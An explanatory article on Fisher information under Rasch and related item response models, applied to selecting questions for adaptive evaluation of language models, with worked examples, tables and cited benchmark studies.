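# Fisher information as a measure of what a test question reveals about an AI model's ability, and its use in adaptive testing

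## Placing models and questions on one scale

Fisher information, named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. In testing, the observation is the answer to a question and the unknown number is the ability of whoever answered it. Exam designers have long used Fisher information to choose test questions. Researchers now use it to choose questions for language models, because the standard question sets, called benchmarks, can contain hundreds of thousands of questions. A full run can take days or weeks (Truong, Tu and colleagues, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, 2025).

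Computing Fisher information requires a rule that links ability to the chance of a right answer. Such rules come from item response theory, a part of psychometrics, the field that measures abilities and other mental traits. An "item" is a question, meaning a single test task with a scored outcome.

### Equal percentages on different questions

Suppose that model A answers questions 1 to 3 and model B answers questions 4 to 6. Each gets two right, so each scores 67%. We can't tell from these scores whether the models are equally good, because B's questions may have been much harder. To compare them, we need results from other models that answered both sets. In the table below, 1 marks a right answer, 0 a wrong one, and a dash a question the model wasn't given.

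| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Model B | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models C, D and E together got eight of nine answers right on the first three questions and one of nine on the last three, so B's 67% is the more impressive result. Everything that follows is based on a response table like this one, with a row for each model and a column for each question. Truong and colleagues assembled a table covering 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, though many of its cells are empty.

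Evaluators usually avoid the problem by giving every model the same questions, so that average scores can be compared fairly. But that is not always possible. Truong and colleagues mention hospitals that cannot share their test data, and security testers who adapt their attacks to each model. An adaptive test deliberately gives different models different questions, because it picks each question based on the model's previous answers.

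### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch model

Item response theory places models and questions on the same line. A model's position is its ability, written θ, and a question's position is its difficulty, written b. The simplest rule connecting them is the Rasch model, in which the probability P of a right answer depends only on the distance between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, P is one half, so a question's difficulty is the ability at which success and failure are equally likely. Rearranging the formula gives P / (1 − P) = e^(θ − b). The left side is the odds of success, so θ − b is the natural logarithm of the odds. The unit of this scale is the logit, and one more logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

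| θ − b | Odds of success | P |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |

The effect of a one-logit step on the chance of success depends on where the step starts. Moving from 0 to 1 logits raises the chance by 23 percentage points, and moving from 1 to 2 raises it by 15.

The formula also has a property that solves the problem of models A and B. Take any two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ and compare their odds on the same question. The ratio is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), and b has cancelled out. The gap between two models is thus the same on an easy question as on a hard one, at least if the Rasch model is right, and it no longer matters which questions a tester happened to use. (Extensions of the Rasch model let questions differ in how sharply they separate models and in how often a guess succeeds.)

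### Calibrating the questions, then scoring a model

Testers start without knowing the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties, so they work in two phases. In calibration, they estimate the difficulties from the recorded answers of many models. The questions and their estimated difficulties form a question bank. In scoring, they hold those difficulties fixed and estimate a new model's ability from its answers to some of the questions.

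*The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) describes a calibration procedure that alternates between two steps. The program holds its current ability estimates fixed and finds the difficulties that best fit the answers. Then it holds those difficulties fixed and finds the best-fitting abilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In Baker's small example, sixteen people answer ten questions. One person, who got everything right, has to be left out for a reason given below. Of the other fifteen, thirteen solved the easiest question and three solved the hardest, and the estimated difficulties of these two questions were −2.37 and 2.06. Truong and colleagues instead assumed that the models' abilities follow a bell curve, averaged over it, and estimated only the difficulties.

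The tester estimates a model's ability from the likelihood, the probability that a model of ability θ would produce exactly the answers observed. To compute it, the tester multiplies together P for each right answer and 1 − P for each wrong one. Suppose a model answers questions of difficulty −1 and 0 correctly and a question of difficulty 1 incorrectly. The likelihood is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or about 0.27, at θ = 0, and about 0.23 at θ = 2. It is highest at θ = 0.80, where it reaches 0.33, so 0.80 is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the model's ability.

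Under the Rasch model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is the sum of u − P over the questions asked, where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope is zero at the peak, so the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. In the example, the three probabilities at θ = 0.80 are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2, the number of right answers. A computer can find the estimate from any reasonable starting guess by adjusting θ until the expected and actual numbers match.

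Two models with the same number of right answers on the same questions therefore receive the same estimate, whichever questions they got right. In Baker's example, four people answered four of the ten questions correctly, and all four received an ability estimate of −0.42. On different questions, the same count gives different estimates. If the three questions above had difficulties 1, 2 and 3, two right answers would put the model at 2.80 instead of 0.80. The method would separate B from A in the same way.

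Truong and colleagues tested the shared scale on real benchmarks. From each dataset, they drew fifty subsets of easy questions and fifty of hard ones, with a hundred questions in each subset, and scored a model that had not been used in the calibration. As expected, the model's average score on a subset often differed greatly from its average on the full dataset. The spread of its ability estimates included the full-dataset value, though this was a lenient criterion. In another trial, they used a model's results on fifty questions to predict its answers to fifty others. Predictions from ability and difficulty scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Predictions from the average score got 0.5, because a single average gives the same forecast for every question and so cannot rank one model's questions.

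### Perfect records and empty ones

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of a model's ability when the model gets every question right. The likelihood is then the product of the probabilities P of each right answer, which all rise with θ without ever reaching 1, so a higher ability always fits better. The same problem occurs when every answer is wrong, because a lower ability always fits better. This happens in every adaptive test after the first question, when the only answer is either right or wrong.

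A question that everybody solves, or nobody solves, also has no finite difficulty estimate. The programs that Baker describes drop such cases. In his example of a hard ten-question test taken by sixteen people, two people had no right answers and nobody solved question 10. After these were dropped, everybody left had solved question 1, so that question was dropped too, which left two more people with no right answers. Dropping them left twelve people and eight questions in the final calibration.

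A less wasteful repair is to add a prior, which describes how plausible each ability is before any answers come in. The prior is usually the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tester multiplies the likelihood by this curve and takes the ability where the product peaks as the estimate. When every answer is right, the likelihood keeps rising with ability, but the prior eventually falls faster than the likelihood rises, so the estimate is finite. For the questions with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, three right answers give an estimate of 0.93.

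The drawback of this repair is that the prior pulls every estimate towards zero. With two right answers, the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.30. The effect shrinks as answers accumulate, but it can matter in a short test, especially for a new model that is much stronger than the ones used for calibration.

### Two assumptions and an arbitrary zero

Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only under two assumptions, which *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) states formally for the basic form of the theory. The first is that a single number, θ, captures everything about a model that affects its answers. The second, called local independence, is that once θ is known, the answers are independent of one another. Among models of equal ability, success on one question must therefore give no clue about success on another. Answers can still be related across models of different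 ability, because a model that solves one hard question is probably strong and will probably solve another. Two questions about the same passage of text could easily violate local independence, and the calculation would then count partly repeated evidence as if it were new.

The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. Testers have to choose where to put zero, because no set of answers could show which version is correct. The program behind Baker's examples sets the average difficulty to zero, whereas Truong and colleagues centre the bell curve of abilities at zero.

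Either choice ties the numbers to one calibration. One of Baker's sixteen people scored −0.42 on a test matched to the group and 1.02 on an easier test, though the person's ability was the same both times. The program had set each test's average difficulty to zero, so zero on the easier test stood for a lower ability. To compare numbers from separate calibrations, researchers first have to link the scales, for instance through questions that the tests share.

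Some scales don't use zero as a reference point. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks AI models by combining their results on many benchmarks. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI fits its statistical model on a raw scale, then maps the results linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### Origins

Item response theory was developed separately in the United States and Denmark at about the same time. In the United States, Frederic Lord set out one- and two-parameter models in a 1952 monograph, using a curve based on the normal distribution (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, in *The History of Educational Measurement*). Allan Birnbaum replaced this curve with the more tractable logistic curve in reports for the US Air Force in the late 1950s, and in 1967 he introduced priors into the estimation of ability. In Denmark,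 Georg Rasch began work on his model in 1952 while analysing data from a military exam, and published it in 1960. He wrote the probability of success as ξ / (ξ + δ), where ability ξ and difficulty δ are both positive numbers. Setting ξ = e^θ and δ = e^b turns this into the logistic formula used today.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, brought the theory to language-processing systems, by their own account for the first time. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They calibrated the questions on the answers of nearly 2,000 crowd workers and then scored a neural network. On contradictions the network's accuracy was 87.9% for the easier sentence pairs and 78.9% for the harder ones, yet its estimated ability was much the same, at 1.54 and 1.78. On easy pairs where one sentence did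 follow from the other, it was right 96.5% of the time, and its ability came out at −0.13, slightly below the average crowd worker, because people found those pairs easy too. (The three kinds of judgement needed separate scales, so the −0.13 and the 1.78 are each a standing relative to people and not two points on one line.)

Later work calibrated on the answers of AI models themselves, as Truong and colleagues did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)

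The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. For single questions, the one-parameter Rasch model remains a common starting point. Clauser and colleagues report that testing organisations most often choose one-parameter models, mainly because they work with modest samples. Truong and colleagues also chose the Rasch model after finding that its two- and three-parameter extensions predicted answers no better on their data, probably because 172 models are too few to estimate the extra parameters reliably.

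## What one answer tells: Fisher information under the Rasch model

The slope of the log-likelihood is zero at the estimated ability. Where the slope is positive, a higher ability would fit the answers better, and where it is negative, a lower one would.

Each answer adds one term to this slope. If a question's term will be close to zero whether the model is right or wrong, the answer will barely move the estimate, so the question is hardly worth asking. Fisher information measures the typical size of the term before the answer is known.

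### The general definition

Statisticians call the slope of the log-likelihood the "score", which has nothing to do with a score on a test. Fisher information at ability θ is the variance of this slope over the answers that a model of ability θ might give:

I(θ) = Var(slope) = E(slope²)

E is the average over possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The variance of the slope equals its average square because the slope averages zero at the true ability. If an answer has probability p, and p′ is the derivative of p with respect to θ, then the slope of log p is p′/p, and weighting it by p gives p′. These derivatives add up to 0 across all possible answers because the probabilities add up to 1 at every ability.

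There is a second way to write the same quantity. Ly, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Fisher Information*, give it as the average of the second derivative of the log-likelihood with the sign reversed, in other words its expected curvature. The two versions agree under mild conditions. We have just seen that the sum of p × slope is zero at every ability. Differentiating that sum with the product rule gives

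E(slope²) + E(second derivative) = 0

so the average squared slope equals the expected curvature. A strongly curved log-likelihood has a narrow peak, which only a few abilities come close to matching. A nearly flat one leaves a wide range of abilities in play.

The idea goes back to Fisher (1922), who defined the "intrinsic accuracy" of an error curve as the weight per observation that a suitable estimate reaches in large samples. *Information Function and Misfit Sensitivity* (Wright and Stone, 1999) reproduces a later passage in which Fisher gave three reasons for calling this quantity information. It adds up over independent observations, it is proportional to the precision of an efficient estimate in large samples, and no summary of the data can contain more of it than the data themselves.

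A summary of data can keep all the information about the quantity being estimated. Ly and colleagues give the example of ten coin tosses, which have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts of heads. The count carries as much information about the coin's bias as the full sequence does. Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers likewise carries all the information about ability that the full set of answers does, which is why two AI models with the same number right on the same questions get the same ability estimate.

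### One question, step by step

As before, u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of a single answer is log P if it is right and log(1 − P) if it is wrong. Under the Rasch model, one formula covers both cases:

log-likelihood = u(θ − b) − log(1 + e^(θ − b))

Differentiating with respect to θ turns the first part into u. The second part becomes e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)), which is P. So

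slope = u − P

A right answer, which has probability P, gives a slope of 1 − P. A wrong answer, which has probability 1 − P, gives a slope of −P. The average is P(1 − P) − (1 − P)P = 0, as it should be. The average square is

P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P² = P(1 − P)[(1 − P) + P] = P(1 − P)

and this is the Fisher information of one Rasch question:

I(θ) = P(1 − P)

The curvature gives the same result with less work. The derivative of u − P is −P(1 − P), and reversing the sign gives P(1 − P).

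As a check, take a question one logit below a model's ability, so that P is 0.73. The slope is 0.27 if the model answers correctly, which has probability 0.73, and −0.73 if it answers wrongly, which has probability 0.27. The squares are 0.07 and 0.53, and their weighted average is 0.197, which equals P(1 − P), or 0.73 × 0.27. Truong and colleagues use this formula to decide which question to give a language model next. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, write it as e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))², which is the same formula with P written out.

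### Why the peak lies where ability equals difficulty

The product P(1 − P) equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)², so its maximum is 0.25, at P = 1/2, which under the Rasch model means θ = b. Partchev (2020) points out in *The information game* that this maximum is the same for all Rasch questions. One question is therefore more informative than another only for a particular AI model, when its difficulty b is closer to that model's ability θ.

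Under the Rasch model, the slope of P against θ is also P(1 − P), so the information is highest where the success curve is steepest, which is where a small difference in ability changes the chance of success the most. Linacre (2006), in *Bernoulli Trials, Fisher Information, Shannon Information and Rasch*, starts instead by requiring that the slope always equal the variance of the answer, P(1 − P), and from this derives the logistic curve of the Rasch model.

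If a model is certain to pass a question, seeing it pass can't change our estimate of its ability. Wright (1996) explains in *Negative Information* that we have the most to learn about a person's ability when we are least sure how the person will answer.

This explanation is right about the Rasch model, but it leaves something out. For any smooth success curve, the information in a right-or-wrong answer is

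I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

*On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (Kim, Ahn and Min, 2025) uses this general form. The numerator reflects how sensitive the answer is to ability. The denominator is the variance of the answer, which is noise to the tester and is also largest at P = 1/2. Unpredictability therefore makes a question less informative unless sensitivity makes up for it. Under the Rasch model it does, because the numerator is the square of P(1 − P), and dividing it by the variance, P(1 − P), leaves P(1 − P).

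Other curves behave differently. Suppose that P were (1 + sin(θ − b))/2, for distances of up to about 1.57 either way. This curve also rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. Its squared slope is cos²(θ − b)/4, and so is its variance, so the information is exactly 1 at every distance and matching difficulty to ability gains nothing. Bickel, Buyske and colleagues (2001), in *On Maximizing Item Information and Matching Difficulty with Ability*, found that this curve, which comes from the cosine distribution, is the borderline case. On one side of it lie curves for which matching is best, including the Rasch curve, and on the other side lie curves for which it isn't. The advice to ask questions that a model has an even chance of passing thus depends on the success curve having roughly the shape that the Rasch model assumes. (Allowing for guessing also moves the peak away from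 50%.)

### How quickly the information falls

The table gives the information at different distances between ability and difficulty. The second column gives the chance of success on a question easier than the model's ability. For a question that is harder by the same distance, the chance of success is one minus that figure, and the rest of the row is the same. The last column relies on information adding up over questions.

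| Distance in logits | P | Information | Share of peak | Questions needed to match 10 at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 94% | 11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 79% | 13 |
| 1.76 | 0.85 | 0.125 | 50% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 42% | 24 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 18% | 55 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4% | 254 |

The information hardly changes near its peak. A question whose difficulty is half a logit away from the model's ability gives only 6% less information than a perfectly matched one, so a tester doesn't need a perfect match, and small errors in the estimated difficulties do little harm. Even a question that the model passes 73% of the time gives almost four fifths of the maximum information.

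The loss becomes serious when ability and difficulty differ by about two logits. Information drops to half its peak at 1.76 logits, where the model passes about 85% of questions that easy or 15% of questions that hard. Further out, information is close to e^−|θ − b|, so each additional logit divides it by nearly 2.72. Wright and Stone sort questions into bands on this basis, rating their efficiency as "excellent" within one logit and virtually zero beyond four.

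This matters for benchmarks on which models score close to 100%. A question that a model passes 99% of the time carries about 1/25 of the peak information, so a thousand such questions provide about as much information about the model's ability as forty that it passes half the time. A question that the model fails 99% of the time carries equally little, so making questions harder adds information only until the model passes them about half the time.

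### A question and an ability together

A question's information, unlike its difficulty, therefore depends on the ability of the model answering it. A question of difficulty 3 carries the full 0.250 for a model of ability 3, but only 0.045 for a model of ability 0 and 0.105 for a model of ability 5.

To give each question a single information value, researchers therefore have to pick a reference ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the ability of the median model in its sample. On three safety benchmarks (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio), the great majority of questions carried little information at that ability, and a small number accounted for most of the total. On a fourth, SimpleSafety, the information was more evenly spread. These values also reflect differences in how sharply the questions separate models, which the Rasch model leaves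 out. Many of the low-information questions could be more useful for testing models much weaker or stronger than the median.

Information values also depend on the unit of ability, so values from two studies are comparable only if both use the same unit. The slope is a change in log-likelihood per logit, so its square is per squared logit, a unit Wright and Stone call "inverse square logits". If a tester stretched the scale so that one logit became 10 points, the peak would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025 per squared point with no change to the test. Some testers replace θ − b with 1.7(θ − b), which, as Chang and Ying mention, brings the logistic curve closer to the normal one. This makes the unit of ability 1.7 times as large and raises the peak from 0.25 to 0.72.

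A larger discrepancy arises when authors measure information about something other than ability. Ly and colleagues calculate the information in a coin toss and get 1 / (P(1 − P)), which is *lowest* at P = 1/2. Linacre also gives this as the Fisher information for a right-or-wrong answer. The formula looks like the Rasch result turned upside down, but it answers a different question, namely how much one toss reveals about P itself. To convert it into information about ability, we multiply by the square of dP/dθ:

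1 / (P(1 − P)) × (P(1 − P))² = P(1 − P)

Suppose a model answers a hundred questions of equal difficulty. If its true chance of success is 50%, the tester's estimate of that chance will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.2 logits of ability. If the true chance is 99%, the typical error is only 1 percentage point, but that corresponds to about a whole logit. Ability is harder to estimate near the top of the scale, even though the success rate is known more precisely, because models of quite different ability all succeed almost every time.

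### Entropy and observed information

Shannon entropy is another common measure of unpredictability. For a right-or-wrong answer it is

H = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, and it peaks at one bit when P = 1/2. Linacre concludes that entropy and Fisher information are "different ways of saying the same thing". Under the Rasch model, both fall steadily as difficulty moves away from ability, so ranking questions by either measure gives the same order for any one model.

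Entropy and Fisher information fall at different rates as a question's difficulty moves away from the model's ability. At a gap of two logits, entropy is at 53% of its peak, compared with 42% for Fisher information, and at P = 0.99 the figures are 8% and 4%. More importantly, entropy measures how uncertain the answer is, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. If every model, strong or weak, passed a question exactly half the time, each answer would have one bit of entropy. But the success curve would be flat, so dP/dθ and the Fisher information would both be zero, and the answers would reveal nothing about ability. The Rasch model rules out such a question by assuming that every question has the same steepness, and the agreement between the two measures depends on that assumption.

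Entropy can still help choose questions if testers apply it differently. *Computerized adaptive testing under nonparametric IRT models* describes a selection procedure based on Shannon entropy for when they can't estimate the slope of the success curve well. In long tests, the procedure becomes equivalent to choosing by Fisher information.

Some authors also distinguish observed from expected information. Observed information is the curvature of the log-likelihood for the answers actually given. Expected information, which is Fisher's quantity, averages that curvature over the possible answers. Under the Rasch model the two are equal at any given ability, because the curvature P(1 − P) doesn't depend on the answer u. The answer affects only the slope of the log-likelihood, which is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one.

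Observed and expected information are equal under the Rasch model, but not under every model. If a model allows for guessing, a right answer can have negative observed information. The difference between observed and expected information also matters for tasks with partial credit.

Magis (2015), in *A Note on the Equivalence Between Observed and Expected Information Functions*, compared models for questions with more than two possible scores. Observed and expected information are equivalent in the family that includes the partial credit and rating scale models, but not in the family that includes the graded response model.

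### When a weak model solves a very hard question

Suppose a model has answered twenty questions of difficulty 0 and got ten right, so its estimated ability is 0. The tester then asks a question of difficulty 4, and the model gets it right. At an ability of 0, the chance of success on this question is 1.8%, and the information is 0.018, about a fourteenth of the peak.

The estimate rises to 0.20, whereas a right answer to another question of difficulty 0 would have raised it to only 0.10. This seems contradictory, because the question with very little information moved the estimate about twice as far as an ideal one would have.

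The explanation is that Fisher information averages over both possible answers, and the surprising one is rare. The table compares the two questions.

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 50% | 1.8% |
| Change in estimate if right | +0.095 | +0.196 |
| Change in estimate if wrong | −0.095 | −0.004 |
| Average squared change | 0.0091 | 0.0007 |

The model fails the hard question about 55 times out of 56, and the estimate then barely changes. The average squared change is about 13 times smaller than for the question of difficulty 0, which is close to the ratio of the two questions' information.

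Surprise, by contrast, describes a particular answer after the model has given it. For a right answer to a hard question, Wright and Stone measure it as e^(b − θ), the odds against success. Here it is about 55, compared with 1 for a question at the model's own level.

The surprising answer also does not make the estimate more precise. The twenty original questions supplied a total information of 5.00 at the old estimate. All twenty-one supply 4.97 at the new estimate, because the original questions are now slightly too easy for the model, so each supplies less information.

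The tester might also doubt that the answer reflects ability at all, since the AI model could have guessed or the answer key could be wrong. Wright notes that discovering a faulty key is also informative, because it makes us reconsider all the statistical information collected on that question. Fisher information doesn't measure the value of such discoveries, because the calculation assumes that the Rasch model is correct.

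This creates a conflict between measuring ability efficiently and checking that the measurement is sound. When a model has an even chance on every question, no single answer is surprising, so none can reveal that something is wrong. Wright and Stone, in *The Standard Error of a Measure* (1999), recommend aiming most questions at the expected ability and adding some about two logits above and below it. Each of these extra questions still provides 42% of the peak information. Even when nothing is wrong, the model has a 12% chance of giving an unexpected answer to one of them, so it takes several such answers to cast real doubt on the result.

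## Questions that separate models sharply, and questions that can be guessed

Under the Rasch model, every question's success curve has the same shape, and difficulty only moves it left or right. Real questions also differ in how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and on multiple-choice questions even a very weak model is sometimes right by luck. Steepness and guessing both change how much information an answer carries, and guessing also changes which questions are best to ask.

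### Discrimination

The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination a, a positive number that sets how steep its curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is still the ability at which P is one half. Each extra unit of ability now multiplies the odds of success by e^a, which is 2.72 when a is 1 and 7.39 when a is 2. If a is 1 for every question, this is the Rasch model.

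The slope of the log-likelihood for one answer is a(u − P), which is the Rasch slope multiplied by a. Fisher information is the average square of that slope, so a enters squared:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

At any given chance of success, doubling a question's discrimination quadruples the information it gives. Discrimination varies from question to question, so it affects which question gives more information, unlike the factor of 1.7 that some testers apply to every question.

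The table shows a question's information at different distances between ability and difficulty. Distances are in logits, on a scale where a question with a = 1 is an ordinary Rasch question.

| Distance | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.235 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

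A question that separates models sharply can be more informative than a less sharp one even when its difficulty is far from the model's ability. A question with a = 2 gives more than 0.25 units of information, the maximum for a question with a = 1, as long as its difficulty is within about 1.3 logits of the model's ability. At that distance, the model passes 93% of the time if the question is too easy, or 7% if it is too hard. A tester who looked only for questions the model had an even chance of passing would therefore reject some sharp questions in favour of less informative ones.

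A steep curve is steep over only a short range of ability. Information drops to half its peak at a distance of 1.76/a from the question's difficulty, which is 0.88 logits when a is 2. If two questions are equally far from the model's ability, the one with a = 2 gives less information than the one with a = 1 beyond about 1.7 logits. Doubling a makes the information curve four times as high but half as wide, so the area under it only doubles.

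Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give an example from their benchmark, ProofGrid, in which language models write and check logical proofs and a program marks the results. One proof-writing question has a discrimination of 1.53 and a difficulty of 1.19. For a model of ability 1.2, roughly that of Gemini 3, the chance of success is 50% and the information is 0.58. For a model of ability −1.0, roughly that of Grok-3, the chance is 3% and the information is about 0.077 (the paper prints 0.07). A Rasch question of the same difficulty would give less than half as much information about the stronger model, 0.25, but slightly more about the weaker one, 0.09.

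These numbers depend on the unit of ability, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou define as one standard deviation of their models' abilities. A discrimination of 1.53 on another benchmark, with other models, could therefore describe a steeper or flatter curve.

Discrimination also changes how a tester scores the answers. The slope of the log-likelihood is now the sum of a(u − P), so each right answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination, and the number of right answers no longer determines the ability estimate. Suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and one with a = 1. An AI model that solves only the question with a = 2 gets an ability estimate of 0.42, and one that solves only the other gets −0.42. Under the Rasch model, both would get an estimate of 0.

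### Guessing

The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor c, the success rate that even a very weak model reaches:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a question has four options, c might be 0.25. The difficulty b is then the ability at which P is 0.625, halfway between c and 1.

The information again follows from the general formula (P′)² / (P(1 − P)), where P′ is the slope of the success curve. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use this formula to choose questions for language models. Putting in the three-parameter curve gives the version that Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, write out:

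I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

This is easier to read if we write L for the chance of success without guessing, which is the two-parameter curve. The formula then becomes

I(θ) = a²L(1 − L) × (P − c)/P

The first part is the two-parameter information. The second is the share of right answers beyond those expected from guessing alone. Guessing therefore always lowers the information, especially for weak models, whose right answers are mostly luck.

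Guessing removes more information at low ability, so the peak moves to a higher ability. Setting the derivative to zero gives its location, b + (1/a) log((1 + √(1 + 8c))/2).

| Guessing floor c | Peak lies above b by | Chance of success at the peak | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.250a² |
| 0.10 | 0.16/a | 59% | 0.206a² |
| 0.25 | 0.31/a | 68% | 0.155a² |
| 0.50 | 0.48/a | 81% | 0.090a² |

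So asking questions that a model gets right half the time is best under the Rasch model, and under the two-parameter model when the questions are equally sharp, but not in general. On four-option questions, the best target is a success rate of about 68%. A question that the model gets right half the time provides information of 0.111a², 28% less than the maximum.

Guessing also makes a question that is too hard less informative than one that is too easy by the same amount. With a = 1 and four options, a question two logits above the model's ability gives information of 0.028, and one two logits below gives 0.076. Without guessing, both would give 0.105. A tester who is unsure of a model's ability should therefore favour easier questions.

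The formula also gives less weight to a right answer that is probably a guess. In the earlier example, a model with an estimated ability of 0 solved a question of difficulty 4, and its estimate rose by 0.20 under the Rasch model. If that question had a floor of 25%, the estimate would rise by only 0.01, because nearly all right answers at that ability would be guesses. A wrong answer would count exactly as much as before, since a lucky guess can't produce one. The right answer would also have negative observed information, because as ability increases from 0, luck becomes a less likely explanation and the log-likelihood gets steeper instead of flattening out.

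For a language model, "guessing" may be a misleading name for the floor. Li and colleagues warn that the floor can reflect a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt, memorised questions or learned shortcuts. It need not equal one divided by the number of options.

### How many parameters to estimate

Each extra parameter must be estimated from the same recorded answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models, so they estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from 24 right-or-wrong answers. Discrimination is especially hard to estimate reliably. If every model above a certain ability passes a question and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination has no finite estimate. The usual solution is to put a prior on the discrimination, just as one is put on the ability of a model with a perfect record.

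In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how well questions keep their high discriminations when calibrated on a different set of models. They collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, split the models into two halves and calibrated the questions on each half separately. The 25 questions with the highest discriminations in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Since information depends on a², a question that keeps 68% of its discrimination gives only 46% of the information at a given chance of success. A rule that selects questions by their estimated information will pick overestimated ones first.

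This is the argument for the Rasch model, and it probably explains why the extra parameters did not improve Truong and colleagues' predictions. Their data covered 172 AI models, but they kept questions that as few as 30 had answered.

The argument against the Rasch model is that the questions plainly aren't equally sharp, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* rejects the model for this reason. Across its six benchmarks, the standard deviation of the discriminations ranged from 46% of their mean on SimpleSafety to 97% on WMDP-Bio. Some of that spread must be noise, particularly on WMDP-Bio, where only 29 models supplied the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they formally tested whether equal discriminations could explain their data, and rejected that hypothesis on all eight benchmarks.

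Both findings can be true, because questions can differ in discrimination while the estimates are too noisy to predict answers any better than assuming all questions discriminate equally. With one or two hundred AI models, a two-parameter model with priors seems a reasonable compromise, since the priors pull the least certain discriminations towards typical values.

Dhar and colleagues still give a reason to be careful. They calibrated translated versions of two benchmarks on about 100 models, separately for each language. The three-parameter model usually fitted best and the Rasch model worst. But discriminations varied far more between languages than difficulties did, although a translated question should behave much like the original. The researchers then kept the half of the questions with the most information at ability 0, and checked whether accuracy on that half ranked the models as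 the full benchmark did. On multiple-choice questions, the median rank correlation for models left out of the calibration was 1.00 with the Rasch model, 0.83 with the two-parameter model and 0.69 with the three-parameter model. This comparison somewhat favours the Rasch model, because plain accuracy gives every question the same weight, whatever its discrimination.

The case for a guessing floor depends partly on the type of question. In the same study, selecting questions with the two- and three-parameter models gave almost the same set for open-ended school mathematics, with an overlap of 0.92 on a measure where 1 means identical sets and random choice gives about 0.33. For multiple-choice questions, the overlap was 0.59. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a floor justified its extra parameter on at most one of their eight benchmarks, but those benchmarks use free-form responses,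 with no options to guess from.

Li and colleagues had over 3,000 models, so they could estimate a floor much more easily. They ran the same adaptive test with two parameters and with three, stopping once the estimated error in ability was small enough. They then estimated each model's score on the full benchmark, using predicted success probabilities for the questions it wasn't asked. The table gives the average error in percentage points under their strictest stopping rule and, in brackets, the average number of questions asked.

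| Benchmark | Two parameters | Three parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4.9 (61) | 2.3 (48) |
| ARC | 6.8 (135) | 3.2 (89) |
| HellaSwag | 3.5 (81) | 2.0 (41) |
| GSM8K | 3.6 (100) | 3.9 (70) |
| WinoGrande | 2.5 (198) | 4.8 (70) |

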